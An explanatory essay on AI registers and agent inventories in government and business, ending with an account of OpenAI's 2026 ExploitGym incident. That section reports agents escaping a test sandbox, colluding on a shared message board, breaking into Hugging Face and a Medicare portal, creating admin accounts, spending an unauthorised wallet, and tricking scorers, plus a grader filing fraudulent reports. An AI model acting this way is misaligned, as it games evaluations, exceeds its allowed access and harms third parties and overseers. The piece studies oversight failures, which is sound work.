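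In March 2025, Parliament's spending watchdog, the Public Accounts Committee, published *Use of AI in Government*. The committee criticized "slow progress" on transparency and noted that departments had published "only a relative handful of records", as quoted in Think Digital Partners' *Government faces uphill struggle with AI* (2025). It also warned that the delay was putting public trust at risk, according to LBC's *Out-of-date government IT systems ‘hampering public sector adoption of AI’*. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that the department responsible had told the committee there should be more records.

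The National Audit Office's 2024 report on AI in government comes closest to a count of the tools in use. The office, which audits government spending, surveyed 87 public bodies in autumn 2023 and found that 37% had deployed AI, typically for one or two uses each. That suggests about 32 bodies with perhaps 50 uses between them, compared with the six records published by May 2024. The comparison is rough because some of those uses would have been outside the standard's scope.

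The government later promised to publish records by the end of 2025 for every in-scope tool that departments had identified as of March 2025. It kept that promise, according to *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*. But the promise did not cover the departments' associated public bodies or tools that nobody had identified. A department that used 20 in-scope tools but had identified only 12 could keep the promise by publishing 12 records, leaving the other eight off the register.

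In March 2026 the Government Digital Service studied whether the records improve public understanding and trust, according to its *Working in the open*. The study does not show how many tools lack a record. The government has also fallen behind on the committee's wider AI recommendations. In May 2026 it moved most of its deadlines from early 2026 to the autumn or later, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026).

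### The Dutch auditors' own list

The Dutch audit is a better measure of what a register lacks. The Netherlands Court of Audit published the full report as *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024) and an English summary as *Focus on AI in central government* (2024).

The Court chose 70 organizations for their effect on citizens and businesses, including ministries, the police and the tax service. It asked each to fill in a questionnaire for every AI system it was using or testing, or had tested in the past five years. All 70 replied, and the Court followed up with those that had left fields empty. It also interviewed 11 of the organizations.

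Of the 433 systems, 120 were in use, 167 were current experiments, and the organizations had ended 141. The status of the other five was unknown. The police had the most systems in use (23), followed by the employee insurance agency, UWV (10).

The share in the register depends on which systems belong there. The Court did not break down the 22 published systems by status or effect, so all but the top figure in this table are upper limits:

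| Compared with | Number of systems | Share in the register |
|---|---|---|
| All systems reported | 433 | 5% |
| Systems in use or under test | 287 | At most 8% |
| Systems that directly affect citizens or businesses | 140 | At most 16% |
| Systems in use | 120 | At most 18% |

The Court also asked whether the organizations had weighed the risks of the 287 systems in use or being tested. They said they had done so for 132 (46%), had not for 81, and did not know for the other 74. The Court did not check the quality of these assessments. Some organizations said they would assess an experiment only once they put it to use, but about a third of the high-risk systems also had no assessment.

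The Court's own list has gaps too. It leaves out military and national security systems, as well as chatbots that officials use through personal accounts. The Court also accepted the organizations' answers without checking that they were correct or complete. A system that an organization forgot would be missing from both lists, so 433 is probably a minimum for what the Court asked about.

The Court did not report the reverse comparison, which would check the register for AI systems that their owners had left out of the questionnaire. This might have found some forgotten systems. Such an omission would probably have meant that the organization's internal records were incomplete.

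### Unpublished and unknown systems

Dutch ministries' letters to parliament in 2025 show that an organization can know about many systems it has not yet published. The finance ministry reported that by the middle of that year the tax service had identified 84 impactful algorithms and dealt with 39 of them. Those 39 became 35 register entries because the tax service grouped some together, and it still had 45 algorithms to deal with.

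The justice and asylum ministries had found 32 algorithms and AI systems that they were supposed to publish, and had published 14 of them, according to a note from the justice ministry (2025).

Other organizations were still working out which algorithms they had. The education ministry (2025) had five entries in May 2025 but did not expect all its departments to finish their inventories until the end of the year. UWV had nine entries, and the social affairs ministry warned in a letter reproduced on berthub.eu that a new inventory method might turn up a few more. Those nine entries may have little in common with the 10 AI systems UWV had in use in the Court's study, because the register includes rule-based algorithms, which the Court excluded.

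Purchased software is a likely source of unknown systems. Organizations had bought 83 of the 287 systems in use or being tested, sometimes as part of existing software. One organization told the Court that there was now a real chance of bringing in AI without knowing it. Several could not rule out that they were using a kind of AI that the EU was about to ban.

These situations look the same to someone reading the register, but they need different remedies:

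| Situation | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Known, waiting for publication | The tax service's other 45 algorithms | Staff time and a deadline |
| Known, withheld | A fraud model whose criteria would help people avoid checks | A partial entry, with the full details in an internal inventory |
| Known, with no need to publish | A minor tool for searching internal documents | None, if the internal inventory includes it |
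| Unknown | An AI feature inside purchased software | A search of contracts, software and accounts |

A legal duty to publish would help most with the 45 algorithms awaiting publication. It would do little about unknown systems, because an organization can't publish an entry for something it hasn't found. It could also discourage organizations from looking if each discovery created more paperwork.

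An internal inventory matters most for systems withheld from the public register, because outsiders can't notice when one is left out. The Dutch justice ministry says its organizations keep internal records in these exceptional cases.

### A register for citizens

The Dutch interior ministry says the register is mainly for transparency toward citizens. For that purpose, it need not list everything. Reading about the ministry's antivirus software does not help someone whose benefits application was rejected, and hundreds of trivial entries could make the relevant one hard to find.

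The audit's figures suggest that this defense explains much of the difference between the 433 systems and the 22 published, but probably not all of it. About two-thirds of the 433 had no direct effect on citizens or businesses. If the 140 that did were in use at the same rate as the rest, about 39 would have been running. Even if all 22 published systems were among those 39, the register would have covered 56% of the AI that citizens had most reason to know about.

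The register's contents also don't closely match its stated purpose. In June 2026, just over half of its entries (757) were in category C, which organizations don't have to publish. Some of the algorithms most important to citizens have the latest deadlines. The office that pays childcare benefits planned to finish publishing its algorithms in 2026, a year after the tax service.

Fraud models are also the ones that organizations have most reason to withhold. In a November 2025 letter, the interior ministry accepted that publishing a model's risk indicators could help fraudsters adapt. It said an organization could publish an entry without those indicators, but must be able to justify any exemption. That seems a reasonable compromise, because people would at least learn that the model exists. The ministry also suggests that decision letters could link to the model's entry.

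The contents of a selective register also depend on who chooses the systems. Organizations rated 30 of the 287 systems as high-risk and 155 as minimal-risk. The Court warned that organizations have an incentive to choose a low rating, because high-risk systems must meet strict requirements under the AI Act. Three organizations gave their fingerprint-comparison systems different ratings (minimal, limited and high risk). All three ratings could be correct, since the Act classifies a system by its use, but a reader can't tell without knowing how each system is used.

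A short register can serve citizens well if the organization chooses its entries from a full internal inventory that an auditor can inspect. Without that inventory, nobody can tell whether the organization left a system out because it was trivial or because the organization didn't know about it.

### The EU database of high-risk systems

The AI Act will make part of this registration mandatory for public bodies in the EU, but not in the UK. Before a public body starts using a high-risk system, such as one that assesses who is entitled to benefits, Article 49 requires it to register itself and its use of the system in an EU database. The entry must link to the developer's entry and summarize the fundamental rights impact assessment and, where the law requires one, the data protection impact assessment. A public body may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the database.

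Entries on policing, migration and border control will go into a section that only authorities can read. Systems that help run critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply, will go into national registers instead.

The Act originally applied these rules to newly deployed systems from August 2, 2026. The EU has since moved to postpone the high-risk rules, and the start date now appears to be December 2, 2027. Public bodies have until August 2030 to make the high-risk systems they already use comply.

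The database will be much narrower than the Dutch register, where only 41 entries, or about 3%, were high-risk AI systems in June 2026. It will also depend on each public body to recognize that a system is high-risk.

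## The company that approved 300 agents and found 18,000

Companies seldom publish lists of their AI, and no body like GAO audits them. Much of the evidence about what they miss comes from firms that sell software for finding it. CrowdStrike, a US security company, gave an example in September 2026. One of its customers, an unnamed Fortune 500 company (one of the largest in the US by revenue), had turned on a feature that searches for agents. Columbus (2026), in *Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running*, reported that the customer had approved 300 agents and that the search found 18,000 on the first day.

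CrowdStrike's president, Michael Sentonas, presented these figures while introducing Falcon Guardian, the product that includes the search. Outsiders can't check them without knowing who the customer is.

### What CrowdStrike counted

The search covered the customer's endpoints, such as laptops and desktop computers. CrowdStrike's customers install a program called the Falcon sensor on each endpoint to record what runs there. In its press release, CrowdStrike (2026) described a live inventory of "every running and dormant agent" on Windows and macOS, including who deployed each one. A product description by CrowdStrike (2026) adds Linux but limits the search to "supported" endpoints. The 18,000 agents included the coding assistants Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Cursor and Kiro.

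CrowdStrike does not seem to have said what it counted as one agent. Suppose an engineer has two coding tools, each installed on a laptop and a desktop, and runs each copy five times a day:

| What counts as one agent | What this engineer adds to the total |
|---|---|
| A product | Nothing, if colleagues already use both tools |
| An installed copy | 4 |
| A copy running at this moment | 0 to 4 |
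| A session | 20 a day |

The 18,000 are most likely installed copies, because a dormant agent has no session to count. But Columbus described them all as active, which would fit running copies better.

The count of 300 approved agents is also ambiguous, because Guardian lets administrators approve agents by type. A single approval of Claude Code could cover 5,000 laptops. If the customer counted approvals by type and CrowdStrike counted installed copies, the two numbers could differ enormously even if every copy were allowed. CrowdStrike would not tell Columbus how many of the other 17,700 agents were shadow AI.

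Even the figure of 17,700 assumes that the search found all 300 approved agents. If it found only 240 of them, and both numbers counted the same unit, the capture-recapture formula would give a total of 22,500.

Other published counts vary just as widely. By March, CrowdStrike's sensors had detected more than 1,800 AI applications across its customers and nearly 160 million instances of them, according to VentureBeat. In September, CrowdStrike told investors that there are roughly 90 agents per employee, citing outside research that it did not identify. At that rate, a company with 18,000 agents would have only 200 employees, and almost every Fortune 500 company has far more. Techzine reported a survey in which the average organization with more than 1,000 employees used 12 agents. Respondents probably counted only agents their companies had built or bought for a particular job and left out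 copies of coding tools.

### What companies say about their inventories

Several security vendors have paid for surveys on this subject. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a nonprofit that promotes secure cloud computing, ran one for Strata Identity and in April published another for Token Security (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on a survey that the research firm EMA conducted for Cequence Security. Çıtak (2026) covered one by Cybersecurity Insiders and the identity-software company Saviynt. Larridin, which sells software for measuring AI use, published its own.

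| Survey | Who answered | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance for Strata, September and October 2025 | 285 IT and security professionals | 21% kept a real-time registry or inventory of agents |
| Cloud Security Alliance for Token, January 2026 | 418 IT and security professionals | 82% had found unknown agents in the past year |
| EMA for Cequence, reported by Mascellino | 202 technology and security leaders | 47% lacked a reliable inventory of agents |
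| Saviynt, reported by Çıtak | 235 senior security leaders | 92% lacked full visibility into AI identities |
| Larridin | More than 350 senior leaders | 38% had a complete inventory of AI applications |

Every sponsor sells a remedy for the problem its survey describes. The questions also differ, which probably explains much of the variation. In EMA's survey, 53% of organizations had an automated central inventory, 18% kept one by hand and 28.2% had only partial visibility, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control*. The 47% without an automated inventory includes companies with manual lists, some of which may be complete. Automated lists can also have gaps that a questionnaire won't reveal.

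The survey for Token is more informative because respondents reported an event: finding an agent they hadn't known about, which proves that the inventory was incomplete at that time. Of all respondents, 82% had found such an agent and 68% reported high confidence in their visibility, so at least half must have been confident despite finding one. Some may have become confident because they found it. The survey doesn't measure how many agents were missing, and some of the 18% who found none may not have looked.

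*Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight, Research Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports the security vendor Reco's finding that 80% of AI tools at large enterprises had no oversight from the IT department. Reco used data from its own software instead of a questionnaire. Its customers may not be typical, but the result doesn't depend on what managers believe about their companies.

### Where a company can look

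CrowdStrike's customer searched its devices. A company can also search gateway logs, access grants, cloud bills and its software suppliers' records, and each source reveals some agents the others miss.

A device sensor can recognize an agent by its files and program names, and can record which program started which. In most default logs, an agent that opens a web browser looks the same as an employee who opens one. CrowdStrike's technology chief told VentureBeat that the company's sensor can distinguish them by checking whether the person or an application such as ChatGPT launched the browser. But a sensor won't find agents that run on a software vendor's servers or on an employee's own laptop that doesn't have the sensor installed.

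A gateway is a server that passes a company's requests on to AI models. Its log can record which key or application sent each request and when, but it omits requests that bypass the gateway. Much of the software an agent uses can also run on a single machine. Reco examined 500 MCP servers, programs that connect agents to tools and data, and found that just over a quarter accepted connections over a network. A network scan would miss the rest.

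When an employee lets an agent read a work calendar, the calendar service usually issues a token, a digital pass that works without the employee's password. The service records each grant of access, including the application, its permissions and who agreed to them. But one grant can cover many agents, and an agent that works through the employee's own browser may not need a grant. The Cloud Security Alliance found that more than two-thirds of organizations can't clearly distinguish an agent's actions from a person's.

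Cloud bills can reveal an undeclared service and the account that pays for it. But they arrive after the agent has run, leave out free tools, and may combine 20 agents in one line. An AI feature inside an existing subscription may have no separate charge. *A scramble for visibility and control, as spend surges* (Hale, 2026) reports that fewer than a third of organizations know what they spend on AI software, and many would therefore struggle even to collect the bills.

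A supplier of sales or office software can often list the agents that a customer's staff have built with it, but the list covers only that supplier's product and the customer's own accounts.

| Agent | Device sensor | Gateway log | Access grants | Cloud bill | Supplier's records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent on a company laptop, with a company account | Yes | If requests go through it | If it uses other company services | Yes | Yes |
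| The same agent with a personal account | Yes | Probably not | If it uses company services | No | The supplier won't normally share them |
| Agent built inside sales software | No | No | Perhaps | Perhaps | Yes |
| Nightly agent on a rented server | If the server has a sensor | If requests go through it | If it has its own account | Yes | Perhaps |
| Agent on a private laptop, using files copied by hand | No | No | No | No | The supplier won't normally share them |

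Device sensors alone would miss many agents. In the survey for Token, respondents had most often found unexpected agents in internal automation or scripting environments (51%) and on language-model platforms (47%), while 40% had found them in subscription software with built-in automation. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out that staff also build useful, authorized agents in these places. An employee may see a new agent there as a shortcut rather than as software that needs an inventory entry.

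### Why periodic lists miss most sessions

A company could search all five sources every week and still have a poor record of what its agents did. In the January survey, the Cloud Security Alliance found that 59% of organizations monitored agents mainly at intervals. Periodic checks can work for a bank's credit model, which may run for three years, but an agent's session may last half an hour and could start and end between checks.

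The average number of sessions running at once equals the rate at which they start multiplied by their average length, a rule known as Little's law:

N = r × T

If a company's agents start 5,000 sessions a day (r) and each lasts 30 minutes, or 1/48 of a day (T), then an average of about 104 sessions are running at once (N = 5,000 / 48). The company runs 35,000 sessions a week, so a single weekly snapshot records 0.3% of them.

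More frequent snapshots help, but they have to be very frequent:

| Snapshot taken | Sessions recorded in a week | Share of the 35,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Once a week | 104 | 0.3% |
| Once a day | 729 | 2% |
| Once an hour | 17,500 | 50% |
| Every 30 minutes | 35,000 | 100% |

The last row holds only if every session lasts 30 minutes. Real sessions vary in length, and a snapshot is more likely to catch a long one. Suppose 4,500 of the daily sessions last 10 minutes and the other 500 last three and a half hours. The average is still 30 minutes and about 104 sessions still run at once, but about 73 of those are long. A manager looking at the snapshot would think that 70% of sessions were long, although only 10% are.

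An inventory should list agents rather than sessions, because one agent may account for hundreds of sessions. A weekly snapshot will usually catch an agent that runs all day, but a snapshot taken at a random time has only a 2% chance of catching one that runs for half an hour each day. Over a year of such weekly snapshots, the chance of catching that agent at least once is about two in three. If the agent runs at 2 a.m. and the company always takes its snapshot on Monday at 9 a.m., the chance is zero.

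A search for installed software avoids part of this problem because the nightly agent's files are still there in the morning. To track sessions, the company needs a log that records each start as it happens. To make 35,000 log lines usable, it must also know which agent each line belongs to. If each line includes an agent ID, the company can group the lines under, say, 40 agents and ask 40 people what those agents are for.

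### Giving an agent an identity

An agent registry supplies that ID. Microsoft's registry, Entra Agent ID, works within the directory that many companies already use for employees' accounts. A new agent might go through these steps:

1. A developer creates a blueprint, which is a template for agents of one kind.
2. The registry creates an identity for the agent, with limited permissions that it can inherit from the blueprint.
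3. The company names at least one sponsor for the blueprint and for the agent's identity.
4. The agent, its owner or its sponsor requests an access package, which grants further permissions.
5. The agent signs in, and the sign-in log identifies it as an agent.
6. The sponsor periodically decides whether the agent should keep its access.

Microsoft also assigns these identities through Agent 365, its service for managing agents. Like Microsoft, Google Cloud offers a registry, which CrowdStrike's software can now work with, according to Mitchell (2026) in *CrowdStrike launches Falcon Guardian for AI agents*.

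Microsoft uses "owner" for the technician who sets up an agent and manages its credentials. Microsoft's "sponsor" is closer to what a bank calls a model's owner. A company that copies the "owner" column from Microsoft's registry into its inventory may therefore list the wrong people.

The company can also stop an agent by disabling its identity. The agent then can't obtain new tokens, though tokens it already has may work until they expire. In a poll by ISACA, a professional body for IT auditors, only 12% of respondents had a documented and regularly tested process for shutting down AI systems, and 56% did not know how long a shutdown would take.

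In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues propose a more detailed identity, with a separate ID for each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. They compare this to identifying a particular Boeing 747 as well as the type of aircraft. If a session went wrong, an investigator could use its ID to find out whom to contact and whether other instances of the same system might have the same fault. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Chan and other colleagues discuss identifiers together with real-time monitoring and activity logs. A company needs the log as well as the ID, because an ID doesn't show what the agent did.

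NIST has been considering a similar choice. In February 2026 its cybersecurity center published a concept paper on identifying and authorizing agents inside organizations, and asked industry whether the details attached to an agent's identity should be fixed or last only as long as a task. A company probably needs both a lasting ID for each agent, so the inventory has something to list, and a temporary ID for each session, to make attribution possible.

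### Agents whose sponsor has left

Suppose an employee builds an agent that answers suppliers' questions, becomes its sponsor, and resigns a year later. Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about what happens next. According to its *Manage agent identities in your organization*, the sponsorship automatically passes to the employee's manager. Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns that nobody is notified of the transfer unless the company sets up workflows that send notifications. The software firm Simform disagrees with both, saying the transfer happens only through one of those workflows.

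If sponsorship transfers to the manager without notice, the manager becomes responsible for an agent he or she may never have heard of. If it doesn't transfer, the inventory still lists someone who has left. In both cases the agent keeps running and the sponsor field is filled in, so a check for blank fields would find nothing wrong. A company that uses the product can find out which happens by removing a test employee's account and checking who is then listed as the sponsor of that employee's test agent.

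Microsoft offers workflow tasks that email the manager and any co-sponsors, and another that transfers the sponsorship. A careful company would also ask the new sponsor to confirm within, say, 30 days what the agent does, and suspend the agent if nobody replies.

Many agents have no named owner. In a survey that the security vendor Zenity commissioned, only 15% of organizations said that more than three-quarters of their agents had a defined owner (Cloud Security Alliance, *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations*, 2026).

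Abandoned experiments are a likely source of the extra agents. Companies in EMA's survey had indefinitely paused or formally ended about 30% of their agent pilots. EMA found that many of these pilots hadn't been cleaned up, even though the agents had credentials and access to live systems. In the survey for Token, only 21% of respondents had a formal process for retiring agents, and 19% were highly confident that they retired them fully. An agent that never entered the inventory is even less likely to be formally retired.

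Expiry dates are a good safeguard because they work even when everyone has forgotten the agent. If an agent's access lasts 90 days and nobody renews that access, the agent loses its permissions. The drawback is that a useful agent will also stop if its sponsor ignores the reminder.

### Agents that start other agents

An agent can divide a task among other agents, which can do the same. If one session starts four others, and each of those starts four more, there are 21 sessions in total. A company whose employees start 5,000 such sessions a day would have 105,000 sessions a day. If each lasted 30 minutes, about 2,200 would be running at once.

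If the new agents use the identity of the agent that started them, the registry has a single entry, and the company can stop the whole group by disabling it. But all 21 sessions appear in the log under the same agent, which makes it hard to find the session that deleted a file. If each new agent gets its own identity, the log is clearer, but the registry fills with entries that nobody chose to create, and each one needs a sponsor.

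Recording the new agents as sessions seems the better default. Each session would have a temporary ID, the ID of the session that started it, and the name of the person at the top of the chain. The company would create a lasting registry entry only for an agent that keeps running after the original task ends.

Permissions and expiry dates should follow the same chain. Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, said at CrowdStrike's conference that an agent's scope "should never be more than the individual that is operating it", as Columbus reported. An agent started by another agent should likewise have no more access than its parent and lose it no later than the parent does. Otherwise a company could retire the parent while the agents it started kept running.

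In the survey for Strata, only 28% of organizations could reliably trace an agent's actions to a person or system across all their environments.

### What a registration gate costs in speed

CrowdStrike's customer could use Guardian to block every agent that isn't on its approved list, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike launches Falcon Guardian to police AI agents at the endpoint* (2026). Doing this on the first day might have stopped thousands of agents that employees relied on. It is safer to list the agents the search finds, give people a few weeks to claim theirs, and then block any that nobody claims.

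Guardian approves agents by type, so blocking alone would not complete the inventory. Once the company allows Claude Code, any employee can run it for any purpose on a managed laptop. The company would know it had allowed the tool, but not that someone in accounting was using it to pay invoices.

In a demonstration, CrowdStrike's software detected an engineer's Claude agent and immediately registered it with an identity service, without anyone filling in a form. Automatic registration could greatly reduce the number of unlisted agents on company devices. The entry would show which employee runs the agent, but someone would still have to explain what the agent is for and decide whether to allow it.

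Human approval takes longer, and its cost depends on what needs approval. Suppose reviewing a session takes five minutes and reviewing a new agent takes two hours:

| What needs approval | Number | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every session | 5,000 a day | 52 on duty every day |
| Every new agent | 40 a week | 2 |
| New agents that can spend money or change records | 10 a week | Half of one person's time |

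Little's law also gives the approval delay. If 120 requests are waiting and the reviewers approve 40 a week, a new request takes about three weeks. An employee who can install a coding agent in five minutes has a strong reason not to wait.

Pogorelec (2026) reported in *87% say their AI controls need to work better* that 87% of 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in revenue thought AI projects needed faster authorization to stay competitive. Of those who thought so, 91% also wanted more effective approval, monitoring and control. One manager at a Canadian healthcare company admitted to uploading company information to an AI app and said that "blocking access doesn't work".

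Some companies seem to have responded by dropping the requirement for IT approval. According to Security Management's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars*, 38% of organizations in IBM's 2026 report required it before deploying AI, down from 45% a year earlier.

Adopting AI quickly may also make agents harder to oversee. Among the companies in Pogorelec's report that had quickly deployed or scaled AI, 25% reported losing visibility, losing control or losing track of agents' permissions. Pogorelec gives no comparable figure for slower companies, so speed may not be the cause.

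As with banks' models, the best compromise is probably to list everything and review only what is risky. The company would register every agent automatically and reserve the two-hour review for the ten agents a week that could do serious damage.

Such a gate could close most of the gap for agents that need their own credentials, but not for those that use an employee's login. In the survey for Strata, 43% of organizations used or planned to use usernames and passwords for agents. EMA found that 54.5% enforced a rule requiring unique identities for all agents, while 32.2% had the rule but enforced it inconsistently. When several agents share credentials, as some did at OpenAI, a company can list them all in its registry and still not know which one made a particular request.

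## How long OpenAI took to learn what its own agents were doing

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had approved the test and knew it was running, but took nine days from the first break-in to learn that its own agents were responsible. One of its teams had seen warning signs about six weeks before the break-in.

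### From the first warning to the discovery

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. The agents used two models: GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that only a few OpenAI staff used and that the company never planned to release. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. But many could reach the same package server, which supplied them with software. Agents had begun leaving each other messages there during training runs in May.

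In a technical report on August 26, OpenAI gave dates for what its staff noticed:

| Date | Who noticed something | What they learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An unnamed internal team | An agent was using the message board, and agents had reached the internet without permission | OpenAI's report does not say |
| June 27 | On-call security staff | An alert came from an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using the message board | Advised that the evaluation could continue |
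| July 5 | Incident responders | Someone had gained administrator-level control of the package server, which had failed the night before | Took the server offline and rebuilt it; evaluations resumed on July 7 |
| July 17 | Staff who knew of Hugging Face's July 16 announcement | An intruder had broken into Hugging Face | Contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to check on OpenAI's own data |
| July 19 | Security staff | An alert pointed to unusual activity in an ExploitGym run | Investigated and began stopping ExploitGym |
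| July 20 | Incident responders | OpenAI's agents had probably caused the Hugging Face intrusion | Told Hugging Face, then the public on July 21 |

The two companies connected OpenAI's agents to the intrusion at Hugging Face by comparing records. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored on another company's service, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server during its investigation.

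On June 27 the on-call staff traced the alert to the right evaluation but let it continue. OpenAI's report doesn't give their reasons, but signs of hacking may have looked normal in a test of hacking. A good inventory could even make this mistake easier, because a responder who finds that the activity belongs to an approved evaluation may consider the alert explained, although the approval doesn't cover everything the evaluation's agents do.

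### A correct list that would have missed the problem

Suppose OpenAI had a complete and accurate inventory entry for the evaluation. By July 12, the entry and the facts would have looked like this:

| Question | Inventory entry | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| What is running? | Agents using the research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | The same |
| Where? | OpenAI's isolated test environment | There and on Hugging Face's servers |
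| What for? | To measure how well the models can hack | Many agents were trying to trick the automated scorer |
| Who is responsible? | The evaluation's owner | The same, but nobody had approved the agents' joint project |
| What can it connect to? | The package server | The package server, the internet and other agents |

To learn what its agents were actually doing, OpenAI needed people or software to read each session's records while the session was running. More fields would not have helped, because the owner would have filled them in with what the agents were supposed to do.

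Later investigations found much that the entry would have left out. OpenAI asked two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behavior between July 7 and July 13. The organizations identified about 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages, and about 700 that had joined the attack, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

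In its first announcement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to obtain the test's solutions. METR and Redwood later found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, and had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could pass off their answers as legitimately earned. OpenAI knew which evaluation was responsible on July 20, but the public did not get an accurate account of the agents' aims until five weeks later.

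### Many agents with one credential

OpenAI had deliberately given many of its research workloads the same credential for the package server, so it could not tell from the credential alone which workload had made a request.

Suppose 1,000 sessions use a server in the same hour, and an investigator wants to know which one made a suspicious request:

| What the log contains | Sessions that could have made the request |
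|---|---|
| The shared credential | 1,000 |
| The shared credential and the host machine, with 20 sessions on each machine | 20 |
| A separate credential for each session | 1 |

The last row holds only if sessions don't share credentials, but OpenAI's agents used the message board to share credentials they had found. A credential identifies the session behind an action more reliably if it expires when the session ends and works only from that session's machine.

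OpenAI could still trace activity to an evaluation, as it did on June 27, and could later use records of individual agents' reasoning and actions to reconstruct much of what they had done. But such reconstruction is slow, and METR worked from about 1,300 transcripts to explain what happened in one week.

A shared credential also makes it hard to stop one agent, because canceling the credential cuts off every workload that uses it. In its July 5 response, OpenAI took the whole server offline and removed the shared credential from new workloads. This closed one route for intruders but did not give each session its own identity. On the rebuilt server, an agent was able to leave messages without presenting any credential.

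Agents had also created their own administrator accounts, and responders removed 22 on July 20. An agent registry would not have listed these accounts, since nobody had registered them, but comparing the registry with the server's list of accounts would have revealed 22 names that nobody could explain.

### Why the warning in May did not help in July

A team at OpenAI saw the message board in late May, and the on-call staff saw it in June. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the board's existence and significance "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for the July 5 response.

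Without that information, the leaders could reasonably treat the problem as a break-in on one server, solved once staff had repaired it. If they had known about the message board, they would have had reason to ask why agents in separate sessions were working together. Rebuilding the server erased the old messages but did not change the agents' tendency to write new ones. By July 8, one day after evaluations resumed, agents had a new message board and access to the internet.

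OpenAI says part of the difficulty was that the behavior did not fit neatly into its categories for safety and security incidents. A researcher might have seen the messages as a curious result of training, and a security engineer might have seen only a misused server.

An inventory note could have connected the board to the July outage if the May team had attached its finding to the entry for the package server, which both training runs and evaluations used. The July 5 responders would then have had a good chance of seeing it. The board first appeared during training runs, but the outage followed activity in evaluations, so a note attached to a training run would probably not have reached the people investigating an evaluation.

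The delay may also have affected the research model, which OpenAI trained while the message board and the route to the internet were available. OpenAI later found that serious cases of unauthorized communication between agents had risen sharply during one of the training runs that contributed to the model. A response in May might have prevented the model from learning some of this behavior.

### Finding every copy to switch off

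After July 20, OpenAI faced the more ordinary inventory problem of finding everything that used the research model or a closely related model.

By July 23, staff had reported shutting down all workloads that used that family of models. On July 29, OpenAI shut down one more, a checkpoint (a version of a model saved during training) that received little traffic. OpenAI had therefore missed a running copy for about six days, even though the whole company was involved in the response. Knight Capital had likewise overlooked one server out of eight. A rarely used checkpoint is especially easy to miss if staff look for models by their traffic.

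OpenAI also stopped training and running models derived from the research model. To do that reliably, a company needs to record which models came from which. Otherwise it may delete the original while a descendant with the same behavior keeps running.

### The Medicare portal

By early August, OpenAI and outside experts were reviewing logs from earlier in the year and had found more cases of agents getting out of control, according to CTech, which cited Reuters. In one case, an agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, and retrieved public and non-public data.

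In November the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used them to reconstruct what happened. These dates are in Australian time, so the breach falls on June 19, which was still June 18 in the United States:

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
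| August 12 | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| September 11 | The agency's staff find the email during a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| September 15 | The agency confirms that the portal has a security flaw | 88 |
| About September 19 | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

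OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records or personal information.

Better monitoring could have shortened the first 54 days, but not the next 29, when OpenAI's security team already knew. The company then sent its warning to an address meant for tips from the public, where it went unread for a day and a half. OpenAI apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and said it should have handled its response better. Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, also apologized to an Australian parliamentary committee, according to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

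A company that registers every agent but reviews only the ones that seem risky could miss a case like this, because research on medical spending sounds harmless. A reviewer would probably have rated ExploitGym among the riskiest evaluations and the Medicare task among the least risky. The risk came from what the agent could reach and how far it would go to finish the task.

OpenAI could find the breach only because it had kept records of the run. The evidence was in its files for almost two months, among what it described as billions of evaluation and training runs, before anyone looked at it.

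### Other cases from OpenAI's records

On September 16, OpenAI disclosed six safety incidents and introduced a process for staff to report safety issues internally (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month, it disclosed that its models had interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways (ABC News, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, 2026).

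By October 16, OpenAI's list had 19 incidents. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI found or disclosed them months later, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). In one, on June 26, a model under test spent cryptocurrency from a wallet that its testers had not given it. OpenAI discovered this in September.

In another case, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first refused its request. A second AI model graded the resulting answers and marked some correct and others incorrect, so OpenAI couldn't rely on the grades to learn how the agent had obtained its answers.

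Graders can misbehave too. On October 6, one tried to upload fraudulent reports of its evaluation findings. A company that uses models to check other models should list the checkers in its inventory too, with their own owners and logs.

### Cases that outsiders found or published first

Hugging Face detected the July intrusion before OpenAI knew about it. In September, independent researchers known as the Nightingale Collective published another case, in which OpenAI's agents had spent about two months using DseWiki, a German programming wiki, to exchange tips on cheating in their evaluations.

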